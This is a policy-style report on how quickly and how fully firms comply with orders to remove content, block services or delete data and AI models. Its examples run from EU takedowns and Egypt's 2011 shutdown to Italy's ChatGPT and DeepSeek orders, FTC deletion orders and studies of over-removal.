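Hosts based outside the EU must appoint a legal representative inside it, but many have not. Member states told the Commission that they had difficulty getting orders to these hosts, which Dutch officials call "homeless". The hosts often have no address where an authority can reach them, which slows orders down. They also respond less to orders and have little reason to fear a fine that nobody can collect.

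Telegram and the Internet Archive had no representative or main office in the EU when Spain sent them its first orders, but both removed the material in under an hour. Evidently someone at each host was reading the messages and was willing to act. A representative is useful mainly when a host isn't reading its messages or isn't willing to act on them.

Small hosts often lack the staff to act quickly. The Commission reports that a project that surveyed 48 European hosts in 2023 found that very small firms knew little about the law and often had nobody on duty at night. An expert from one host told FRA that a start-up with one or two people is very unlikely to manage anything in under 24 hours. But one official had dealt with many small hosts that took the rules very seriously, and with large platforms whose teams were tiny or unprepared.

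### Months online without an order

Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) report much slower takedowns in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*. From the EU's public database of moderation decisions, they took the 2024 entries that five platforms had explicitly labelled as removals of illegal content. For each of the roughly 513,000 entries, they measured the number of days between a user posting the content and the platform acting on it.

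They summarised the delays with an exponential survival model, in which the share of illegal items still online *t* days after posting is

*P*(*t*) = e^(−*t*/τ).

The model assumes that an item faces the same chance of removal every day it is online. τ is the average number of days that an item stays online. Half of items are gone after about 0.69τ days, and about 37% remain after τ days. The daily chance of removal is about 15% for TikTok, where τ is six days, and about a third of one percent for YouTube.

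| Platform | Entries | Average delay (τ) | Half removed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days | 4 days |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days | 21 days |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days | 60 days |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days | 94 days |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days | 198 days |

The last column comes from the model, which fits short delays reasonably well but underestimates how many items stay up for a very long time. The true averages are therefore probably longer.

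These numbers measure time from when a user posts an item, not from when an authority orders its removal, and in most cases no authority ever sent an order. A video that went unnoticed for nine months and was removed ten minutes after the first complaint counts as a nine-month delay. The platforms' own reports for 2024 give median times of under 24 hours from notice to action. Truong and colleagues conclude that a large part of the delay comes before anyone has flagged the content, but they could not measure how large because the database does not record when the platform first learned of an item.

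The delay also depends heavily on the type of content. About 92% of the YouTube entries concern copyright, where the owner may not discover a copy for months. YouTube's average for hate speech was 12 days. It also labelled 254 entries as court orders, with an average delay of 174 days, but that includes a long period before any court ruled, so it is not evidence that YouTube was slow to obey. TikTok's average for terrorist content was eight days, although hosts nearly always remove such content within an hour of receiving an order. The difference is a rough measure of how long it takes to find the material.

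The averages also may not be typical of moderation in general, because the study left out decisions that platforms attribute to breaches of their own rules, which make up more than 99% of the total. Removals of content that platforms class as illegal may well be slower, since they often follow a complaint and a legal review.

Truong and colleagues also simulated how illegal posts spread through a network of about 10,000 accounts. When the average delay was under nine hours, removal cut the amount of illegal content in circulation, its views and the number of people it reached by about 95% or more. With an average delay of a day, views and reach fell by only about 60%. Beyond 46 days, removal had almost no effect on how much illegal content was circulating. The exact thresholds depend on assumptions, such as that illegal posts are no more appealing than legal ones. But if they are roughly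 right, the two days that an authority may spend before sending an order matter far more than whether the host takes 50 minutes or 70 to comply.

### Egypt: a country offline in minutes

Switching off a whole service is a much bigger job than taking down a post. On 28 January 2011, before a day of planned mass protests, the Egyptian government had the country's internet providers disconnect their customers from the rest of the world.

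Outsiders could measure this because each network on the internet announces to its neighbours which addresses it can deliver traffic to, and they pass the announcement on. If a network withdraws these routes, the withdrawal spreads around the world within minutes, and computers elsewhere can no longer reach the network. Renesys, an American company that monitored such announcements, saw Telecom Egypt, the state-controlled operator, begin withdrawing its routes at about 00:12 local time. Four other large providers followed one by one over the next 13 minutes. By 00:34 about 3,500 routes were gone and nearly all of Egypt's networks were unreachable.

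James Cowie of Renesys thought the sequence looked like people receiving phone calls one after another. If he was right, each provider probably acted within minutes of its call. But the routing data don't show when the government contacted the providers, and they may have had hours of warning. The 22 minutes therefore measure how quickly the shutdown took effect across the country, not how quickly any firm acted after receiving the order.

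The providers also had very little choice. Vodafone, which ran one of Egypt's mobile networks, said that the law obliged it to comply, and that the authorities could have closed its network themselves, in which case service would have taken longer to restore. A firm in that position gains almost nothing by waiting for its lawyers. The engineering was also easy, because network engineers withdraw routes all the time.

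One provider, Noor Group, stayed connected until late on 31 January. Its customers included the Egyptian stock exchange, though nobody has established whether the government spared Noor deliberately. The other providers announced their routes again on 2 February, more than five days after the cut-off, and most of the country's networks were reachable within about half an hour.

### Italy: a day to block ChatGPT, four weeks to bring it back

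OpenAI had more room to resist when Italy's privacy authority, the Garante, ordered it to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy through ChatGPT. The order was dated 30 March 2023, published the next day and effective immediately. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training its models on that data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI had 20 days to report what it was doing about these problems, and faced a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover.

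OpenAI blocked users in Italy on 31 March, the day the decision was published. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company deferred to the Italian government, although he believed OpenAI was following privacy law. The exact time OpenAI received the order is not public, but the block came at most about a day and a half after the decision.

OpenAI could act quickly because it ran ChatGPT on servers under its control and already knew how to geoblock a country, having kept the service unavailable in several. The Garante knew whom to contact because OpenAI had a representative in the EU, though no office there. Obeying the order also probably harmed OpenAI less than fighting it would have, since Italy was a small part of its market and a dispute with one European regulator could easily have spread to others.

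The return took much longer. On 11 April the Garante set out what OpenAI had to do by 30 April for the ban to be lifted:

- publish an explanation of how it processed people's data, including the data of people who had never used ChatGPT;
- rely on consent or "legitimate interest", two of the legal grounds in EU privacy law, instead of on its contract with users;
- let people correct or erase false information about them, and object to the use of their data for training;
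- ask users in Italy to confirm their age.

OpenAI also had to run an information campaign and, by the end of September, introduce an age-verification system. It restored ChatGPT in Italy on 28 April with a new privacy notice, a form for objecting to the use of data in training and a page asking users to confirm that they were adults, or at least 13 with a parent's permission. The Garante welcomed the changes but continued its investigation.

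OpenAI blocked the service in about a day because it only had to cut off access, but it took four weeks to meet the conditions because it had to design new tools and agree with a regulator on what they should do. An order to fix a system while keeping it available should therefore take far longer than an order to switch it off, even if the firm is equally willing to obey both.

### What goes with minutes, hours and weeks

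Firms act within minutes when they have almost nothing to decide. A removal order gives a large host an exact web address and a one-hour deadline, with no procedure for contesting the order first, and the host's staff already use a deletion tool every day. Egypt's internet providers could shut down service with a routine command, and the government could have cut them off anyway.

Firms seem to take hours or a day to obey an unfamiliar order that covers a whole product. Lawyers and senior managers have to agree on what the order requires, but the firm can then stop the service from its own servers. Examples include OpenAI's block in Italy and Anthropic's shutdown of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which took hours. Small hosts can take just as long to act on an order about a single file when nobody is awake to handle it.

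When firms take weeks or longer to act, it is often because they don't know about the material, as with most of the old videos on YouTube. Sometimes the authority has no working address for the firm and no way to punish it, or the order calls for a new feature that engineers still have to build. These causes explain more of the delay than the difficulty of switching something off.

A long notice period can make a firm look very fast. TikTok's American suppliers cut off service to the app on time, but they had almost nine months between the passage of the law against it and the date it took effect. They could settle the legal questions and plan the engineering well before the deadline, so their punctuality is a poor guide to how quickly they would act on an order that arrived without warning.

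## What remains available after a firm says it has complied

A firm can meet its deadline and still leave people using the system. It may switch a service off in only one country, withdraw an app but leave the website up, or delete a file that other people have already downloaded. When TikTok disappeared from American app stores, for instance, people who already had the app could soon use it again.

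A firm has not fully obeyed an order if it leaves open a route that the order covers and the firm could close. If the only remaining copies are on strangers' computers, the firm may have done everything it could, even though the order has achieved little. The hardest cases, including the two best-known disputes about worldwide removal, are those in which the firm could easily close a route but says the order doesn't require it to.

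### Google and the right to be forgotten

In 2014 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), held that people can ask a search engine to stop showing certain links when someone searches for their name. The web page stays online but becomes harder to find. Google granted many such requests but removed the links only from its European versions, such as google.fr, so someone in Paris could still find them on google.com.

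In May 2015 the CNIL, the French data-protection authority, ordered Google to remove links from every version of its search engine when it removed them at someone's request. Google refused, according to *Google v CNIL* (2019), a case summary by the London barristers' chambers 5RB. It later offered to use geoblocking as well, which would hide a link on all versions from anyone who appeared to be searching from the requester's home country. The CNIL thought this was not enough and fined Google €100,000 in March 2016. CJEU (2019) describes the fine as a response to Google's refusal to cover all its domain names.

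The CNIL argued that google.fr and google.com are two ways into the same search engine, and that a person's right to privacy should not depend on which address a searcher types or whether the searcher has hidden their location. A link that remains visible abroad can still harm someone in France, for example if a foreign employer looks them up.

Google replied that a French regulator had no right to decide what people in other countries could find. It argued that countries balance privacy and access to information differently, and that if France could impose its balance on everyone, so could a government that wanted to hide its crimes. Zalnieriute (2020) notes in *Google LLC v. Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL)* that Microsoft and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, also argued against worldwide removal.

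Google won on the main point in September 2019, when the CJEU ruled that EU law did not require it to remove links worldwide. It did have to remove them from the versions of its search engine for all member states and discourage people in the EU from reaching them through other versions, according to the court's press release, CJEU's *The operator of a search engine is not required to carry out* (2019). The headnotes to CJEU's *Google v CNIL* (2019) show that the judges agreed with the CNIL that a link visible outside the EU can have effects inside it, and that EU lawmakers could therefore require worldwide removal. But lawmakers had not done so, and many other countries do not recognise a right to have links removed. The court left national authorities free to order worldwide removal in a particular case after weighing the interests involved. France's highest administrative court annulled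 the penalty in March 2020.

Google could have closed this gap at any time, because it controls every version of its search engine. It chose to leave the links up elsewhere, and the court decided that it was entitled to. But its original practice would probably have failed the test that the court set in 2019, since opening google.com takes no effort and Google did nothing to discourage it. The geoblocking that Google introduced during the dispute came much closer to passing. The CNIL lost the case, but by then it had already got a more complete removal inside France than Google first offered.

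### The Sydney church stabbing

On the evening of 15 April 2024, a man repeatedly stabbed Bishop Mar Mari Emmanuel during a sermon at a church in Sydney. An 11-second video of the attack spread on social media. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, asked the large platforms to take it down. Some removed it altogether, but X did not. The regulator sent X an informal request on 16 April and, later that day, a binding removal notice listing the addresses of 65 posts.

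X agreed to geoblock all 65 posts in Australia. The regulator said this wasn't enough, because many Australians get around such blocks with virtual private networks (VPNs). It wanted X to delete the posts or hide them from everyone worldwide. On 22 April it obtained a temporary Federal Court injunction requiring X to hide them from all users within 24 hours. X reportedly left them visible outside Australia while the injunction was in force.

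In *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024), the Federal Court of Australia had to decide whether to extend the injunction. Justice Kennett's reasons are unusually useful because he distinguished what it would take to remove the video from what the notice could legally require.

1. Australian law defines material as removed when no user in Australia can reach it. The judge took this to mean everyone physically in the country, including people using VPNs. By that definition, X's geoblocking had not removed the video.
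2. But a removal notice can require only "all reasonable steps" towards removal. Deleting the posts would have been reasonable in the ordinary sense, since other platforms had done it and American law did not prevent X from doing the same. The judge held that this was the wrong test. The question was what the law could reasonably require of X, taking into account everyone the removal would affect.
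3. Worldwide removal would let an Australian official decide what people everywhere could see on X. Countries normally leave such decisions to one another, so the judge expected Parliament to say clearly if it wanted to give the regulator that power. He found no clear statement in the Act.

On 13 May he refused to extend the injunction. He added that it would probably have done little good, since people could still find the video on other sites. He also said that expert witnesses for both sides agreed no American court would enforce it.

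The regulator's best argument was that X was inconsistent. In *Applicant's submissions Interlocutory Hearing* (2024), the eSafety Commissioner pointed out that X removes posts worldwide when they break its own rules, and objected only when Australian law required it to. This is good evidence that X could easily have removed the posts at issue worldwide. It doesn't show that the law required X to do so, and a firm can, without contradiction, want to make global removal decisions itself and deny every government that power.

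The regulator then dropped its Federal Court case, as The Conversation's *Elon Musk says he won a battle for free speech in court* reported, so there was never a full trial. The ruling is a provisional view that one judge reached over a weekend. Even if he was right about the notice, the injunction was a separate order that bound X for three weeks, and his later refusal to extend it did not excuse X from obeying it while it was in force.

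The two courts reached similar positions. A firm that geoblocks can comply fully even though some people in the country still get through, provided the order asks only for reasonable steps or for measures that discourage access. Whether a firm has completely disabled something therefore depends on how the task is described. X disabled all 65 posts for users with Australian network addresses and none for users with foreign ones. Without imposing a worldwide ban, a platform can block more of the people who get through by also checking other signs of location, such as the country of a user's phone number, but this will still miss some users and wrongly block some people abroad.

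### DeepSeek in Italy: the app went, the website stayed

Italy's order against DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, is a clear example of how a service's availability can differ between channels. DeepSeek's chatbot became a worldwide success in January 2025. On 28 January the Garante, the privacy regulator that had stopped ChatGPT two years earlier, asked the company how it used Italians' data. By the next day the app was gone from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. Reuters' *DeepSeek cannot be accessed on Apple and Google app stores in Italy* reported that Apple's store displayed a notice that the app was unavailable in the customer's country.

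DeepSeek told the Garante on 29 January that it had itself removed the app. It also said it had not entered the Italian market, had no plans to and was not subject to the GDPR. The Garante rejected this argument because people in Italy were using the service. On 30 January it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy as soon as the company received the order.

The Garante's order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), records that officials found the app gone from both stores that day, and that the code on DeepSeek's website that led to the stores did not work. But the website was still up, and people who already had accounts could log in as usual. New users might have had trouble registering, which DeepSeek blamed on cyberattacks.

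The order required DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. It did not explicitly tell the company to take down its website, but a chatbot can hardly answer someone in Italy without processing what they type, so in practice the order covered every route to the service. Removing the app closed only one of them. DeepSeek had also withdrawn the app before the Garante issued the order, so the withdrawal shows how the firm reacted to an inquiry rather than to an order.

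The website was apparently still serving Italy at the end of the year. Italy's competition authority had opened a separate case in April 2025 over DeepSeek's failure to warn users clearly that its chatbot makes things up. In its decision of 16 December, AGCM (2025) describes the web version as accessible from Italy since November 2023 and says that DeepSeek removed the app "voluntarily". The authority's staff had used the chatbot six days earlier, and it answered a question they asked in Italian. The decision does not mention the Garante's order.

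DeepSeek settled that case by promising Italian-language warnings and an Italian translation of its terms of use. According to its *Formulario impegni* (2025), the form setting out these promises, the company would show the Italian terms to anyone with an Italian network address. It could therefore recognise most of its Italian users and could have blocked them, as OpenAI did in 2023. The competition authority described the translation as the site's first national version. Within a year of telling one Italian regulator that it had no plans to enter the country, DeepSeek had agreed with another to adapt its service for Italian users. The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026) reported that the company could be fined up to €10 million if it did not make the changes.

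DeepSeek chose to leave its website accessible in Italy. It may sincerely have believed that the order was unlawful, but it was technically able to block the site. It probably acted differently from OpenAI largely because the Garante had less power to enforce an order against it. DeepSeek told the competition authority that it had no offices outside China, and the Garante found that it had not appointed a representative in the EU. This explains less well why DeepSeek co-operated with the competition authority, which was no better able to enforce its decisions against a company in China. But translating its terms and adding a few warnings required little of DeepSeek, whereas obeying the Garante would have meant losing all its Italian users.

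Italian internet providers could have cut off more of the remaining access by blocking DeepSeek's web address, although such blocks are also imperfect. DeepSeek had also published the weights of R1, the model behind its sudden popularity, so any company could run R1 on its own servers and offer it to Italians. An order addressed to DeepSeek would not stop them.

### American orders to delete a model

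Orders to delete a model are meant to deal with copies. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has used them against companies that trained models on improperly obtained data. It reasons that a company that deletes such data shouldn't keep benefiting from it through the model.

Everalbum, a Californian company, ran a photo-storage app called Ever and used some of its customers' photos to develop face-recognition technology. It settled with the FTC in January 2021. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* set out what it had to delete:

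- within 30 days, the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts;
- within 90 days, the numerical descriptions of faces that it had made without users' consent;
- also within 90 days, "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" with the biometric data it had collected from Ever's users.

Developers often build a new model from an old one, so a firm that deleted only the first version would keep most of what it had gained. The words "in part" in this order meant that the firm also had to delete later models built from it. The firm could keep material that another law required it to preserve, as long as it told the FTC what it was keeping and why.

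As proof, the company had to send the FTC a written statement for each deletion, sworn under penalty of perjury. A year later it had to submit a longer sworn report. The order did not require an outside audit like those in the AI Kill Switch Act. To check compliance itself, the FTC could demand records within ten days, interview employees who agreed, and have its staff pose as customers.

Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, confirmed in January 2022 that it had deleted the models. Mintz (2024), an American law firm, concludes that FTC orders "have led to the destruction of algorithms." That is probably true, since lying would have exposed executives to prosecution. But the evidence is the company's own report, and the FTC does not appear to have announced any inspection. The company also had little to lose, since it had already shut down the Ever app and said that its latest face-recognition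 model did not use Ever customers' data. Deleting models it had already replaced is weak evidence of how a firm would respond to an order to destroy its main product.

In March 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo accepted a similar order over a weight-loss app for children. The FTC (2022) announced that they had to destroy anything they had built with data collected in violation of children's privacy law. *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information Without Parental* (2022), a note published by the law firm Wiley, reports that the deadline was again 90 days and that the proof was again a sworn statement. In May 2023 the FTC proposed the same remedy for an education company that had misused pupils' data. Meredith Whittaker, a former FTC adviser who runs the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, told CyberScoop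 that the remedy works because "the data and the models are where the money is." On the deterrence account, that value might also tempt a firm to keep a copy.

Deletion is harder to enforce once the firm under order has shared the data. In December 2023 the FTC required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete images from its face-recognition system and to tell third parties to delete theirs. Rite Aid couldn't search those companies' servers to check that they had.

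In a more recent case, a company said it had deleted data and models that no public order required it to delete. The dating site OkCupid gave about three million users' photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014 without telling the users. The FTC settled with OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group in March 2026. The settlement prohibits them from misrepresenting how they handle personal data, according to Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026). The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing, but on 7 April Clarifai certified to the agency that it had deleted the photos. It then told a member of Congress that it had also deleted the models trained on them, as The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reported. Even if this is true, deleting the models twelve years after Clarifai received the photos does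 not undo whatever the company and its customers had already done with the models.

### Certificates that turned out to be wrong

A certificate of deletion can be false even when the firm means it. Suppose a firm has 100 copies of a dataset on servers, backup disks and staff laptops, and a careful search has a 99% chance of finding each one. If the chances are independent, the probability of finding them all is

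0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

A firm that swore nothing was left would then be wrong nearly two times out of three. Real searches don't work quite like this, because a firm that forgets one storeroom will miss everything in it. But the more copies there are, the less likely the firm is to have found them all.

Google made a mistake of this kind with the data its Street View cars had collected. Between 2008 and 2010, while photographing streets, the cars also recorded fragments of emails and other traffic from unprotected home wireless networks. In November 2010, Google promised Britain's privacy regulator, the ICO, that it would delete the British data. In July 2012, Google wrote to the ICO to apologise, saying it had checked old disks by hand and found that it still had some of the data. The ICO replied that keeping the data appeared to breach the undertaking Google had signed. In June 2013, the ICO ordered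 Google to delete what remained within 35 days and warned that failing to do so could be contempt of court.

Google made the same mistake in Ireland, even with an outside witness. In May 2010 it deleted the data "identified as being from Ireland" in front of an independent third party, which confirmed the deletion in writing. Two years later Google told the Irish regulator that some Irish data had survived. The third party could confirm that Google had destroyed the disks it presented, but not that those were all the disks holding Irish data. An audit of a deletion is of little use unless it starts with an independent search for copies.

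Google probably kept the leftover disks by mistake, since it reported them itself and had little use for the data. But it had the disks the whole time, and a more thorough search in 2010 would have found them, so the case falls somewhere between a deliberate choice and a failure the firm could not have prevented.

Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, is a more suspicious case. It had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. Facebook learned of this in December 2015 and demanded that the company delete the data, and Cambridge Analytica certified that it had. In March 2018 *The New York Times* reported that it had seen some of the raw data, and Facebook acknowledged reports that some of the data had not been deleted. Cambridge Analytica denied keeping any. Facebook sent forensic investigators to the company's offices only after the story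 broke, more than two years after it first demanded deletion.

That demand came from a private company, so it is evidence about certificates rather than obedience to governments. A sworn statement to the FTC carries a risk of prosecution that a letter to Facebook did not. But in both cases the recipient relies on the word of the party with the most reason to hide something. The FTC issued its own order to Cambridge Analytica in 2019. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, identifies it as the first to require the deletion of algorithms as well as data. The firm had filed for bankruptcy the year before, so hardly anyone was left to carry out the order.

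### Open-weight models that their makers withdrew

The developer of an *open-weight model*, an AI model whose weights anyone can download and run, loses control of the copies once it publishes the weights. In April 2024 a Microsoft team released a language model called WizardLM-2 and withdrew it almost immediately, explaining that it had forgotten to test the model for toxic output. Other people had already downloaded the weights and reposted them. The licence allowed copying, so Microsoft had little legal basis for objecting.

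Much the same happened with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford found that a collection of images used to train it included child sexual abuse material. They recommended that sites stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 unless those models had safeguards. In August 2024 the AI company Runway deleted its copy from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, without giving a public reason. Other users soon uploaded a replacement there, and people kept downloading it. The main effect of the deletion seems to have been that software that fetched the model from Runway's page stopped working until somebody changed the address.

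Neither withdrawal followed a government order, and the two examples don't measure how much of a withdrawn model remains available. That is difficult to measure even in principle. Hugging Face counts downloads from its own site, but nobody counts the copies on private computers, and without that total nobody can calculate what share of the copies a withdrawal removed.

The sharing sites can do more than the developer. Hugging Face could search for files identical to the withdrawn one and remove them, though automatic matching tends to miss versions that users have compressed or trained further. A regulator could order both Hugging Face and the cloud companies that run the model for customers to do this, but private copies would still be out of reach.

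An order to withdraw an open-weight model can reasonably require the developer to take down its own copy, stop offering the model through its own service and ask sharing sites to remove duplicates. If the developer does all this, the remaining copies are not evidence of disobedience. But the developer chose to publish the weights knowing that it could never get them back. A regulator that wants to be able to switch off such a model therefore has to act before its release.

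## When firms disable more than they were told to

An authority will probably complain if a firm leaves part of a system running, but there may be no complaint from anyone if the firm shuts down too much. A firm can therefore look perfectly obedient while doing a lot of unnecessary damage. In 2011, for example, an Indian news website received a complaint about one reader's comment and deleted all 15 comments under the article.

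### Why removing too much can be cheap

A host can face a fine or a lawsuit for leaving illegal material up, but usually risks only an annoyed user if it removes something lawful. It also has to pay someone to check whether material is legal. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Empirical Evidence of Over-Removal by Internet Companies Under Intermediary Liability Laws* (2021) points out that granting every request may be rational, particularly for small companies that can't afford lawyers.

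Suppose a host receives a complaint about a post, and knows from experience that 5% of such complaints are justified. Leaving an illegal post up costs it $2,000 on average. Removing a lawful one costs $2 in lost business. A lawyer charges $50 to check the post and is always right.

| What the host does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Leaves the post up | 5% × $2,000 = $100 |
| Pays the lawyer to check | $50 |
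| Removes the post without looking | 95% × $2 = $1.90 |

The host removes the post even though it is 95% sure that the post is lawful. It would do the same if only one complaint in 500 were justified. A larger fine for leaving illegal posts up would change nothing, because the host already removes every post that draws a complaint. It would behave differently if removing a lawful post cost it $60. Removing a post without checking it would then cost $57 on average, and the host would hire the lawyer.

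Users rarely penalise platforms for wrongful removals. In a 2019 survey by Jon Penney, which the Stanford list summarises, only 34% of 1,296 people said they would challenge a removal they thought was wrong. Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec ran an experiment on a possible remedy, in which a user pays a deposit to take the dispute to an outside body and the platform must refund it if the user wins. Their results suggest that platforms would then remove less indiscriminately and that more cases would be decided correctly.

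Firms probably have less incentive, or none, to remove more than they were told to when an order covers something they sell, because taking that down costs them far more than $2.

### Complaints that should have failed

Several researchers have tested hosts by sending them baseless complaints. In 2003 Christian Ahlert, Chris Marsden and Chester Yung put a chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, long out of copyright, on two websites, one hosted by a large British internet provider and the other by an American one. They then claimed copyright on behalf of a nonexistent John Stuart Mill Heritage Foundation. *How Liberty was lost on the internet* (Ahlert, 2004) reports that the British provider took the site down almost immediately, while the American one replied with detailed questions. Copyright Evidence's *Ahlert, Marsden and Yung (N.D.)* adds that the American provider was following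 US copyright procedure, which requires a complainant to declare good faith under penalty of perjury.

The researchers stopped there, so nobody knows whether the American provider would have removed the page if they had lied. The provider gave no sign of having looked at the page. Two providers are too few to compare two legal systems, but the test suggests that a formality can stall a bogus complaint even when nobody reads the material.

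The Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom repeated the test with ten Dutch providers in 2004. It uploaded an 1871 text by the novelist Multatuli, labelled as public domain, and then complained about it from a Hotmail account in the name of an invented society. *The Multatuli Project* (Nas, 2004) reports that seven providers removed the text. The fastest took three hours and told the complainant that it normally required written proof but had made an exception. Another sent the complainant its customer's address and telephone number without being asked.

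Of the three providers that left the text up, only XS4ALL showed that it had looked at the page and realised that the author was long dead. One of the others never dealt with the complaint, and the other doubted that the society existed. By design, the fictitious customer never replied. A real customer would often have objected, so the 70% removal rate probably overstates how often a lawful page would have come down. However, some providers gave the customer a day or less to respond, and a real customer could easily have missed that deadline.

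In India, new rules in 2011 gave companies 36 hours to act on a complaint. For *Intermediary Liability in India*, Dara (2011) sent deliberately flawed notices to seven prominent companies on behalf of the Centre for Internet and Society, a research organisation in Bangalore. Six of the companies removed material in response.

| Company | What the notice named | What disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| News site B | 1 reader's comment | All 15 comments under the article |
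| News site C | 1 reader's comment and the site's own article, among other things | 8 of 22 comments, but not the article |
| News site G | 2 readers' comments | Those 2 comments |
| Search engine A and web portal D | The home pages of 3 websites related to gambling | Every page of the 3 websites |
| Search engine E | The same 3 home pages | The 3 links |
| Shopping site F | Listings for a brand of nappies, which supposedly harmed children | Nothing |

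Six out of seven may be slightly too high, because portal D had rejected the notice and may have lost the links only because it used E's search engine. The gambling complaints also had some basis, since two of the three websites did offer online gambling. But those two also had sections for games of skill such as chess, and the third only published papers on the mathematics of games of chance.

News sites B and C deleted 21 comments that nobody had complained about. Many were ordinary political remarks, such as arguments for and against legalising gambling. This is what we would expect if the sites were trying to save effort, because deleting a run of comments is easier than judging each one.

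The refusals also fit this explanation. News site C defended its own article as a discussion of a public issue, but deleted readers' comments on the same subject. Dara concludes that companies spend their lawyers' time on the material they value most. The shopping site, which hosted product listings, had a law firm threaten him with legal action, but that could be because the complaint about nappies was absurd. News site C's differing responses are better evidence, because the same company was answering the same notice.

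Haste doesn't fully explain these removals. Dara argues that 36 hours is too short for a proper legal review, but search engine E took a week and still removed the links.

Across the three tests, 14 of 19 companies took something down. That figure isn't a reliable estimate of the industry rate because the samples were small, the researchers chose the companies, and the newest test is 15 years old. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society notes that many studies of over-removal come from academics and advocates with a particular interest in free expression, and that little data comes from people harmed by material that stayed up.

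### How many complaints are questionable

A host that grants every complaint makes few mistakes if nearly all complaints are justified. To estimate how many are, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, had law graduates check a random sample of copyright requests by hand. The sample came from more than 108 million requests that companies, mainly Google, had passed to the public archive Lumen over six months.

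Nearly 30% of the requests were of questionable validity. One in 25 targeted material that did not match the work the sender claimed to own, which would amount to about 4.5 million requests in the whole collection. Another 15% may not have identified the work or the material clearly enough.

Google was acting on 97.5% of requests around the time the study came out, according to TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”*. If that rate held for the sample, Google must have granted at least nine in ten of the questionable requests, even if every request it refused was questionable. But granting a questionable request doesn't necessarily mean a wrongful removal. A badly written notice can still point to a pirated film, and a notice about a website that has already closed does no harm.

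A separate sample of requests to Google's image search looked much worse, with 70% raising serious questions. One person had sent 53% of the sample, and all of her requests were probably invalid. Without them, the questionable share falls to about 36% (17 of the remaining 47 percentage points). An Israeli study on the Stanford list found something similar. Two thirds of the requests about Israeli websites weren't about copyright, and most of those came from a single abusive sender. Of the genuine copyright requests, at least 88% concerned clear infringements. Hosts could therefore avoid many mistakes with little effort by tracking who sends bad notices, without checking every item.

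Critics objected to how the press reported Urban's findings. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* argues that the 30% figure describes notices sent mainly to Google, not all copyright notices. The objection is fair, because Urban and colleagues found that most of the companies they surveyed received relatively few notices and still had people review them. Google helped fund the research and would benefit from lighter liability, though the researchers say that neither of their funders influenced the work or saw the results before publication.

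A French government survey from 2020 comes closer to counting wrongful removals. Of the people who had an upload blocked, 58% challenged the latest decision, and 56% of those challenges succeeded, so about a third got their material back. The true share of mistakes could be higher, because many people never complained, or lower, because some may have misremembered.

### Vanished comments in Germany, France and Sweden

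The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University in the United States, collected comments that had disappeared from popular Facebook pages and YouTube channels in Germany, France and Sweden. Its *Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024) reports that legal experts judged between 87.5% and 99.7% of them to be legal. According to Leuzinger, who blames the threat of fines for the over-removal, the sample was several thousand comments from large pages and channels run by media organisations and politicians. Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017, for example, required platforms to delete obviously illegal material within 24 hours and set fines of up to €50 million.

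The figures don't show that the law caused the deletions. People delete their own comments because they regret them or have lost an argument. Newspapers and politicians remove insults and spam from their pages. Platforms enforce their own rules, which forbid much legal content. They attribute nearly all their moderation decisions in the EU to these rules, so the threat of a fine probably had little to do with their share of the deletions, though a platform might have made its rules stricter because of the law. The Future of Free Speech itself says that "platforms, pages, or channels" may be removing too much, and it found that only 25% of the pages and channels published specific moderation practices.

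The percentage of deleted comments that are legal would also be high if the law had no effect. If 99% of comments are legal and people delete them at random, 99% of the deleted comments will be legal. To measure a law's effect, researchers would have to compare deletions before and after it came into force, or between similar countries with and without such a law. *Enforcement Through the Network*, a legal comment on the German act, calls it debatable whether the act is uniquely to blame for any chilling of speech.

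### Piracy Shield: 30 minutes to block

In Italy, firms block some lawful websites because orders require it. Under a 2023 law, owners of broadcasting rights enter the internet addresses of illegal football streams into Piracy Shield, a platform belonging to the communications regulator, AGCOM. Internet providers must block each address within 30 minutes, and neither they nor AGCOM checks the request first.

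Some requests give an IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet, instead of naming a website. Thousands of unrelated websites can share the same address. In February 2024, less than a month after the system started, a block on one IP address made more than 40,000 websites unreachable from Italy. The address belonged to Cloudflare, an American company that delivers and protects other firms' websites. That October, a rights owner reported an address that Google Drive and YouTube depend on, and both services went down in Italy for several hours.

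AGCOM doesn't publish the list of blocks. In *90th Minute*, Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues reconstructed most of it in 2025 from a leaked copy, which they checked against two websites where users can look up individual addresses. They looked for websites that the blocks affected but nobody had reported, and inspected by hand those that still worked. In June 2025 they found 510 that had nothing to do with streaming, including the sites of a car mechanic and a nunnery. Blocks on 131 IP addresses accounted for 508 of them. Another 665 unrelated websites had been affected earlier. They consider these counts a minimum, because they couldn't see every website or classify many of those they found.

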